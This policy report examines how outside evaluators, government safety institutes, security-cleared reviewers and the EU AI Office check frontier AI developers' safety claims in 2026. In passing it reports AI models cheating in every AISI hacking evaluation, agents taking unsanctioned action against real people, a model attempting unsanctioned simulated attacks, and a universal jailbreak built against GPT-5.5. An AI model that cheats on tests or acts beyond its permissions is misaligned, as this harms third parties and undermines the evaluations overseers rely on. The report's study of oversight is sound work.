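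In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him calling this the key step in verifying any commitments to pace AI development. The logic is that a company has little reason to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals are keeping the same promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

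Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is good evidence that embedding evaluators is feasible. Charnock and colleagues point to similar arrangements in nuclear power and meat production as well as banking, and companies in those industries still protect their trade secrets. But a bank supervisor works for a government and has legal powers that the bank cannot cancel. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR is too small and too close to the company to be a meaningful check.

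Anthropic began carrying out its pledge within about a month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had started receiving employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto its findings.

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is more restricted. It involves METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine the four claims about subversion. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes a six-week project and says its access is not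 comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and finds the partners credible, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, given Transluce's own description. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

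### Few evaluators and revocable access

AI companies keep turning to the same few evaluators. METR is working inside Anthropic and has assessments planned at OpenAI, so a blind spot at METR could affect the scrutiny of both companies. The Frontier Model Forum calls the supply of third-party assessors "relatively nascent". AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks each company to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. This would help with blind spots but spread a small pool of specialists more thinly.

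Small teams can still find things, as METR's one-person exercise at Anthropic showed, but they struggle more with large and urgent jobs. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators also could not query the model involved. The paper recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would take far more people than these early projects had. Money is part of the difficulty. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought funding on the order of $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026.

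Independent evaluators cover biology and chemistry unevenly. OpenAI's new assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, and METR did not review the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which narrows the gap. OpenAI has also had biology experts try their own scenarios on models that do not refuse and score how much the models would help a novice, but these experts contributed to OpenAI's assessment rather than publishing their own. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators form consortia or subcontract to specialists when no single organisation has all the necessary skills.

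The hardest objection to answer is that a company can withdraw an evaluator's access. METR takes no payment for its assessments, so a developer cannot punish it by cutting a fee, but it still needs the developer's cooperation to do this work. METR's best reply is that in November, while it depended on Anthropic for access, it said publicly that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold. That is better evidence of independence than any written policy, although it does not show how METR would behave if a company threatened to end the relationship.

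The evaluators mostly accept that they cannot rely on goodwill alone. The AI Evaluator Forum wants protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and it wants such conditions to be increasingly codified and enforced. It regards embedded evaluation as a supplement to other forms of oversight.

A company that expelled an evaluator after an unfavorable report would draw attention. It could more easily give the evaluator slightly less access next time, and outsiders might never notice. Transluce will partly address this by publishing what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

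## The case for government safety institutes

A developer can end METR's access, but a legislature could give a public body a legal right to examine models, as the European Union has done for its AI Office. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do not depend on developers' money, but so far both have relied on developers to give them access voluntarily.

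Public funding matters because an evaluator that depends on fees has a reason to please its customers. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, argues that public bodies should do more when companies and private evaluators both have incentives other than preventing harm. The paper is mainly about who should design tests, but its reasoning also applies to judging the results. It cites a review of nine auditing regimes in other industries, which found that public bodies, or private auditors they appointed, tended to do more of the testing and judging where risks were high and information was sensitive. This pattern doesn't prove that the arrangement worked better.

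State evaluators can also draw on secret information about threats. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* presents this as the one benefit only state bodies offer. This benefit matters less in some fields. For example, Thurnherr and colleagues note that much of the testing for biological risk needs no security clearance.

Public bodies also answer to elected politicians. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the US Commerce Secretary asking why CAISI had lost two directors since April and why officials had reportedly blocked its reports. The letter doesn't guarantee an answer, but METR has no duty to explain its staffing to Congress at all. AISI has also been open about its own failures. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it later published an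 investigation of the cause.

### How the institutes get and test models

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests models before release, by agreement with their developers, and again afterwards. In 2024 it focused on chemical and biological misuse, hacking, autonomous action, effects on society, and the strength of developers' safeguards. It has since begun testing companies' internal monitoring systems by attacking them.

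In October 2024, AISI described a pilot that splits testing into three tiers to fit the short time before a release. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If they suggest a worrying jump in ability, staff spend another week or two on manual elicitation and some expert probing. The last tier takes several weeks and can include trials of how much a model helps people. The first tier is the weak point, because if the automated tests miss an ability, staff won't run the longer tests that would have found it. AISI called it an open question how far results in one tier can substitute for those in the next.

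CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. Its staff test AI models' chemical, biological and hacking abilities, study the security of AI agents, and compare American models with foreign ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

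The two institutes differ most in what they publish. AISI regularly publishes results on named models and research on testing itself, some of which bears directly on rule-out claims. It found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes the agent's measured ability, and it found models cheating in every one of its hacking evaluations.

CAISI has become quieter. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* cited a Reuters report that the department had taken down the page announcing the May agreements. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order. CAISI and AISI still published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July.

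### The dispute over GPT-5.5

In April 2026, OpenAI decided that its model GPT-5.5 was High but below Critical in hacking ability. In its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing, OpenAI based the claim that the model was below Critical partly on a new test. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a large computing budget and set it to work on widely used, well-defended software. The model found credible flaws and in some cases gained partial control over how the software behaved, but it never produced a complete, working attack of critical severity.

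AISI and CAISI both tested GPT-5.5 before release, using a near-final version and another that refused less often. AISI had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best previous result was three in ten, though with so few attempts the difference means little. AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small company networks by itself if they were poorly defended and the attacker already had a way in. The model failed a separate simulation of an attack on an industrial control system.

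None of this contradicts OpenAI's finding, because the Critical threshold concerns *hardened* targets. But AISI noticed that performance was still improving when the model reached the limit on computing. One success in ten is therefore a lower bound, and AISI could not tell from its tests how high the rate would go with more computing.

AISI took the validity argument as far as extrapolation. It estimated what a test result implied about real networks and said which features of real networks its simulation left out. It left the decision inference, from the model's ability on real networks to a risk level, to OpenAI.

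CAISI's reported findings were narrower and mostly comparative. Its specialists saw a marginal increase in hacking ability over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. In biology, its tests did not indicate a broad increase over a version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse. OpenAI published these findings as a short summary in its own document.

In six hours, AISI's experts built a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got the model to answer every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI responded by changing the safeguards several times. AISI could not check whether the final setup worked before OpenAI released the model, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem.

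In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim accepted that OpenAI's safeguards might be good enough but objected that the public had only the company's word for it. He complained that a company was "grading its own homework" and argued that no frontier developer should make the final decision on release. OpenAI did have other grounds for confidence. Its outside testers had found that the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified, and the company also monitors accounts and can ban them.

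Hashim is right that a check was missing, but its absence supports a smaller reform than he wants. He did not show that GPT-5.5 had reached the Critical threshold or that officials would have chosen a better risk level. AISI lacked a working copy of the final safeguards and the authority to hold up the release until it had tested them. A right to retest would have fixed that without making the government responsible for every threshold decision, though it would probably have delayed the release for a short time.

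### Other assessments

AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, shows how quickly a pre-release result can go out of date. AISI's main finding was that the model had improved significantly on multi-step attack simulations. This finding measured performance and did not judge whether the model had crossed any Anthropic threshold. AISI later received a newer version of the model, which did better and was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. Anyone who had used the first test to rule out that ability would have been wrong about the newer version.

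The Kimi K3 assessment came closest to a judgment. AISI and CAISI found that the model trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. They also found, as quoted in Khanna's letter, that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". The second finding is a conclusion about whether a protection works, but it doesn't place the model above or below a risk threshold. Kimi K3 is also easier to review because its weights are public, so an institute can test it without asking the developer.

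In these cases the institutes supplied evidence for threshold decisions that others made. This is partly a matter of principle for AISI, which said in 2024 that the science was too young for an evaluator to certify a system as safe. AISI also planned to set its own capability thresholds and define in advance which test results would count as crossing them, but OpenAI's account of AISI's work on GPT-5.5 mentions no such threshold.

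The US government can influence a release without making any public finding. OpenAI began its release of GPT-5.6 with a preview for a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, though OpenAI still set the risk levels itself. Officials can therefore get results without legal powers, but when they make a request privately, outsiders can't examine their reasons.

### Access by agreement

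President Trump's executive order of June 2026 brought the US government closer to making threshold decisions itself. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model's hacking ability, measured in a classified process, makes it a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

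Developers can also decline testing. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, quotes a clause stating that the order authorises no mandatory licensing or "preclearance". Outsiders cannot check the threshold either. The administration finished designing the voluntary tests in August, but an official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

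Defenders of voluntary access can point to CAISI's 40 evaluations. A company will find it more awkward to refuse a government than a nonprofit, and a willing company may share more than a law would require, such as models without safeguards. But companies' willingness is least reliable when a finding would hurt them, which is when a review matters most. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could require companies to give model access to them or to evaluators they name. A statute could set that as a minimum and leave companies free to offer more. Some American bills would go further and let authorities block a model.

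### Changes of government and staff

CAISI's recent history is the best argument against relying on a government institute. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration reorganised and renamed. By the end of September 2026, NIST was calling it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

Its leadership has also been unstable. In April it lost its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Khanna. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned three months later, although a Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The director of NIST then ran CAISI as well.

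Politicians of both parties want a more durable institute. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has called for a law making CAISI a permanent part of NIST. Senator Ted Budd, also a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, in a letter released with his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Permanence alone would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026. A permanent institute can still lose its director in a week or be ordered to stop publishing. The law would also need to give the director a fixed term and require the institute to report. Protected funding could come from a budget set several years ahead, or from a compulsory levy on developers, similar to the charges that fund some bank supervisors. A levy would mean taking developers' money again, but they could not withhold it after a bad review.

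Law can only partly solve the staffing problem. AI companies can outbid any civil service for the few people who understand both models and dangerous science, and Thurnherr and colleagues add that bureaucratic inertia slows agencies in new fields. CAISI employs only US citizens and generally requires them to work in person. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on 30 September, stated that none of CAISI's six teams was hiring. That could reflect a budget or a hiring freeze as easily as a lack of candidates.

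AISI's early hiring suggests that a government institute can recruit skilled staff despite the difficulty. Within its first months it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and by May 2024 its technical team included more than 30 researchers. An institute can also bring in outside experts on contract, which Thurnherr and colleagues favour when a test needs both rare skills and classified information. However, coordinating these experts takes extra work.

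### A reviewer that is also a customer and an opponent

Anthropic told the Pentagon not to use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Transformer reported that by late April 2026 a federal appeals court had refused to temporarily limit the designation but would still decide the case on the merits.

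The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, and Transformer noted reports that the agency was using Mythos Preview despite the designation. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered. One agency could therefore be using Anthropic's model and assessing its danger while its parent department fought the company in court. There is no evidence that this has distorted a finding. But a developer in Anthropic's position could reasonably fear that a harsh assessment was punishment, and the public could suspect that a mild one was meant to protect a tool the agency found useful. Neither could check, because the test is classified and its results are not published.

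The reported reason for Burns's removal suggests that the quarrel had already affected CAISI. There is a fair argument for keeping a company's former employees out of reviews of that company, especially if they still hold its shares. Barring them from an institute that reviews the whole industry is much harder to justify, and would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models.

CAISI's role in the rivalry with China gives it a reason to be tougher on foreign developers than on domestic ones. Its duties include analysing global competition in AI, and Budd praised it for publicising security flaws in Chinese models so that Americans could avoid them. In the summer of 2026, its most prominent public finding was about a Chinese model, while officials had reportedly paused its public reports.

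One remedy is to separate the reviewer from the agencies that buy or use AI. This favours a body like NIST over the NSA, provided the reviewer controls its own publications. Another is review by more than one government. Britain's AISI is not involved in the Pentagon's quarrel, and on 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. But British officials have little leverage over a company based in California, so they may need its goodwill even more than American officials do.

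## Security-cleared review of nuclear and biological risk claims

To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a reviewer has to know which information a would-be builder lacks. That knowledge is secret. An expert without a security clearance could see that a model gave a long, confident answer, but could not tell whether it was right or would help the builder.

Developers face the same limit. Anthropic explained in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it did not test the model for nuclear risks itself and left that work to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

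### Restricted Data, and why biology differs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category of secrets called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of the nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. Unlike most American secrets, which an official has to classify, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so lawyers call it "born secret". Read literally, the law could cover information that a company's AI model derived from public sources, though the courts have never settled how broadly it applies.

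A developer's safety team can't simply write a realistic test of a model's nuclear knowledge, because a good enough question and its correct answer might be Restricted Data. Cleared specialists can't help informally either. Even saying that an answer is wrong could give something away, and under the Energy Department's "no comment" policy, they are not to confirm or deny the accuracy of classified information that appears in public.

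No comparable law makes biological knowledge secret as soon as it is produced. Universities, hospitals and companies do much of the research and publish a lot of it. In late 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to withhold details of bird flu experiments. The board had no power to classify the work, and one of the two laboratories was Dutch. Both papers were published in 2012, after the board reversed its recommendation.

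Governments keep some biological information secret, such as intelligence about foreign weapons programmes and the results of some defensive research. A clearance therefore helps a reviewer judge who might misuse a model and what those people already know. A virologist without a clearance can still judge many of the model's answers, though testers have good reason to keep dangerous answers confidential even when no law requires it.

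### The nuclear classifier

NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. By the time Anthropic disclosed the work that November, it had released a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

After a year of this testing, the partners started to build a safeguard, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. It is a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and harmless ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they made it. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial prompts, which it generated from examples supplied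 by NNSA. NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly. Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic didn't have to hand over its users' conversations and NNSA didn't have to reveal secrets.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were right overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at just over 300, which would leave only about 80 harmless prompts. Even with no false alarms in a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4%.

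That matters because concerning conversations are rare in real use. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 nuclear conversations are concerning. A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 harmless conversations along with nine or ten concerning ones. Anthropic found false alarms when it applied the classifier to real traffic, for example when events in the Middle East prompted people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic.

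These figures measure the classifier fairly precisely, but they don't show whether Claude could help anyone build a weapon, because the classifier only recognises what a conversation is about. NNSA's own tests of Claude address that question, but Anthropic does not publish the results, so the public knows almost nothing about this ability.

### Interagency testing and its position in late 2026

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop tests and red-team AI models together in fields including nuclear, chemical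 and biological security. The institute chairs the taskforce, so it can draw on nuclear and medical specialists whom it could not hire itself. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

A month later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 presidential memorandum behind the group. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, the 2024 memorandum had told the department to lead, through NNSA, the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. NIST had presented TRAINS as a way of carrying out the same memorandum.

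The new memorandum mainly aims to speed up military and intelligence use of AI, and its public text does not require testing of commercial models for nuclear or biological danger. But it calls for a classified annex and for standard testing methods from the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence, so the old duty may survive in secret. The executive order of the same month covers only hacking. Agencies may well still be testing for nuclear and biological danger without a public requirement to do so.

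NNSA's partnership with Anthropic is also in doubt. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology, an NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of the technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, March 2026). It is unclear how that review ended. The June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore stop buying from a developer and keep testing its models, which would be sensible because a dispute with the developer does not make its models less dangerous.

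ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, cited two former officials who said the White House had recently begun informally supervising CAISSI. Critics feared the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings. Others thought the move could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI.

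AISI does comparable work in Britain. In 2025 the government said that AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) count 30 models that AISI assessed between 2023 and 2025. AISI was still testing and publishing in the autumn of 2026, so Britain has the steadier programme. But AISI's stated priorities in 2024 did not include nuclear weapons.

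### How a cleared review runs

Anthropic has disclosed parts of the procedure. The rest of this outline follows from the rules for handling secret information.

1. Cleared specialists write the test questions and keep them. The questions can't leak into a model's training data, but the developer can't point out a bad one either.
2. The developer supplies a copy of the model, preferably one that rarely refuses, to run on a computer system approved for secret work. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service for Secret and Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. It could provide room for such tests, though NNSA presented it as part of a general modernisation.
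3. Cleared staff put the questions to the model. The developer's engineers know best how to bring out its full ability, but most of them have no clearance and can't take part.
4. Cleared experts grade the answers, judging both whether they are correct and how much they would help. The answers stay inside the secure system.
5. Officials decide what they can tell the developer. Anthropic's system card reported that NNSA shared only high-level metrics and guidance.

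A rule-out claim could be wrong if the testers are less skilled at elicitation than the developer, because a capable model may then score badly. It may also not apply to the model the company is about to release if the copy tested is months old.

Only part of the validity argument needs a cleared reviewer. Judging whether an answer is correct, and whether it would matter to a weapon-builder, requires secret knowledge. Common weak points in rule-out claims include how often the model refused, how many attempts it had, which tools it used and how long the testers worked. Checking these mostly doesn't require secret knowledge, so an uncleared evaluator could do it from a record with the questions and answers removed.

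### Verdicts without reasons

In June 2026, the US government cited national security in ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said that it received no specific details of the concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, and it disabled both models for everyone.

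*Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* (Sy and Hudgins) reported that Amazon's chief executive had told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models could do the same things. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told the programme that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the researchers' report considered the government's response excessive.

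Outside experts could read and dispute the evidence in that case because it came from a company and mostly concerned hacking. They could not do the same with a nuclear finding, and the developer would have to guess what to fix. It might refuse harmless questions from engineering students while missing the real problem. People who knew about the government's long quarrel with Anthropic could not tell whether the verdict was sound or a punishment. A favourable verdict is no easier to check, because a company can truthfully announce that NNSA tested its model without anyone outside learning what NNSA found.

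Giving security clearances to a few of the developer's employees would help with the first problem. They could read the reasons and contest them inside the secure system, but they could tell their colleagues only what to do, not why. Thurnherr and colleagues note that some people in private industry can get clearances, but that developing tests on a large scale with classified material is hard for private firms, and impossible with the most sensitive material.

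### Four proposed remedies

A public summary is the easiest remedy. It could name the exact version of the model, describe the elicitation methods, give a one-sentence verdict and record whether any reviewer dissented. Readers still couldn't check the central judgment, but they could see whether the test was a serious attempt. However, announcing that a model can help with a weapon would draw the attention of people who want to make one. If an agency published only its reassuring findings, readers could take its silence about a model as a sign of danger. The agency could avoid this if it were free to publish every verdict after a fixed delay, long enough for the developer to add safeguards.

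A second cleared team could repeat the grading without seeing the first team's verdict. The US weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore already do something somewhat similar when they review each other's assessments of the nuclear stockpile. A second laboratory would probably catch a poor question or a careless grade, but it would protect less against political pressure, since both laboratories answer to NNSA. A British team would be outside that chain of command, and a 1958 treaty already lets the two governments exchange secret nuclear information. The team would still need American permission to see the material, so it could not review a case that the US government wanted to hide.

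Members of Congress can read classified material because of the office they hold, which makes Congress the obvious body to oversee a secret process. They are better placed to judge how an agency reached its conclusion than whether the conclusion was right. For instance, they could ask whether the developer had a chance to reply or whether the White House changed the wording. For technical questions, they could call on the Government Accountability Office, which has auditors with clearances and already examines NNSA's work.

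So far Congress has mostly sent letters. Despite a letter from Senator Budd, CAISSI was still not publishing in November. In October, Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to require independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). A law requiring the agencies to send every verdict, with its reasons, to a named committee would achieve more than further letters.

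The most useful remedy for biology is to give uncleared experts stand-in tasks, which use similar skills without the dangerous content. Thurnherr and colleagues give the example of testing how well a model helps users carry out and troubleshoot laboratory methods. Outsiders can repeat such a test and publish the results. The weakness is that the results apply to the real task only if the stand-in resembles it. A cleared team could check the resemblance once and vouch for the test, and uncleared evaluators could then run it on each new model. NNSA did something close to this when it checked the labels on Anthropic's artificial prompts. The approach would be harder to apply to nuclear weapons, where the choice of stand-in might reveal which step is difficult.

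Stand-in tasks are most informative when a model fails them. If a model can't solve ordinary laboratory problems despite thorough elicitation, it probably can't guide a novice through a dangerous project. A pass is ambiguous because the real task may be much harder. o3 had already beaten experts on most of OpenAI's biology tests, so ordinary stand-in tasks are becoming less useful for ruling out danger. Harder tasks will have to resemble the dangerous work more closely, and more of them may need security-cleared reviewers.

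## The European Union's scientific panel and external evaluators

METR, AISI and CAISI can usually examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a legal right to examine models on the European market without the developer's consent, and does so through its AI Office. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

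Two outside groups can help the AI Office check developers' claims. A panel of 60 experts advises the office and can formally warn it about a model. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to bring in external evaluators.

### Which models count

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots. A risk is systemic if it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to something like public health or security. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

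The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need about 116 days to do that many. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before running any safety tests.

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses this threshold, or after learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission rejects insufficiently substantiated arguments.

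This is a rule-out claim addressed to a regulator, and it needs the same validity argument as any other. If a company uses 2 × 10^25 operations but trains its model badly, and the model scores far below the leading models, the company has to defend each inference from those scores to real-world ability. The Commission should examine elicitation most closely, since the company benefits from a bad score.

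The last step, deciding whether a model's abilities create legal obligations, is unusual because the law defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models rather than to a fixed level of danger. A developer could argue that its model no longer has high-impact capabilities because rivals have overtaken it, even if it can still do everything that worried regulators a year earlier.

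The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the category, using criteria such as its number of users. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter thought the compute threshold would soon cover too many models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would be covered, but that estimates put hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold and give developers a fast, reliable way to contest the presumption. A fast procedure would spare the AI Office a lot of unnecessary work but leave less time to find flaws in a developer's argument.

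### The panel of independent experts

Article 68 of the Act provides for the scientific panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The panel has at most 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission chooses them after a public call and, if suitable people apply, must appoint one to three nationals of each EU country and of the countries most closely tied to the EU's market. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries.

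The Commission announced the scientific panel's first 60 members on 1 June 2026, more than eight months after applications closed. The members, most of whom work in universities, nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. One member, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs a separate United Nations panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief it published in September on the Hugging Face incident.

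Panel members can't be employed by an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They publish declarations of interest, which must cover relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules. Former employees are eligible. One member, Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, used to work at OpenAI. Letting former employees serve seems better than the policy that reportedly led to CAISI losing its director.

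The rules are less clear about people from evaluation organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, is on the panel, and Apollo now has staff inside OpenAI by agreement with the company. The regulation refers to the expert's own contracts, not the employer's. The Commission has to consider conflicts when it assigns tasks, so it can keep a member off tasks involving a particular developer. Excluding everyone from such organisations would deprive the panel of many of the people who know most about testing frontier models.

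### From an alert to a recall

The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning to the AI Office about a particular model. The panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk category, according to *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision. A majority of all members must agree, which means 31 votes when the panel is full.

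| Provision | What can happen | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 90 | The panel sends an alert | The AI Office must start a measure or close the alert within two weeks of receiving a complete one |
| Article 91 | The Commission demands documents and information | It must explain why it needs them |
| Article 92 | The AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints, evaluate the model | The purpose must be to check compliance when documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risk |
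| Article 93 | The Commission requires the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | It can require risk reduction only after an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern |

To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access through the model's ordinary software interface or by deeper technical means, including source code. It can appoint panel members to do the testing. Before the Commission requires measures, the AI Office can open a dialogue with the developer. If the developer makes promises in that dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding.

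The Commission can use these powers without an alert, so an alert matters most when the AI Office is hesitating, because it forces a decision within a short time. But the AI Office can suspend the deadline by asking for more information. It must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but the regulation does not expressly require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

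Getting evidence for an alert could be difficult. The panel can't itself demand documents from a developer. A rapporteur, the member leading a task, needs the support of a third of the panel to ask the AI Office for help, and the AI Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and the appointed contributors, normally two, can see them. A majority of 31 would then include at least 28 people who had not read the confidential evidence.

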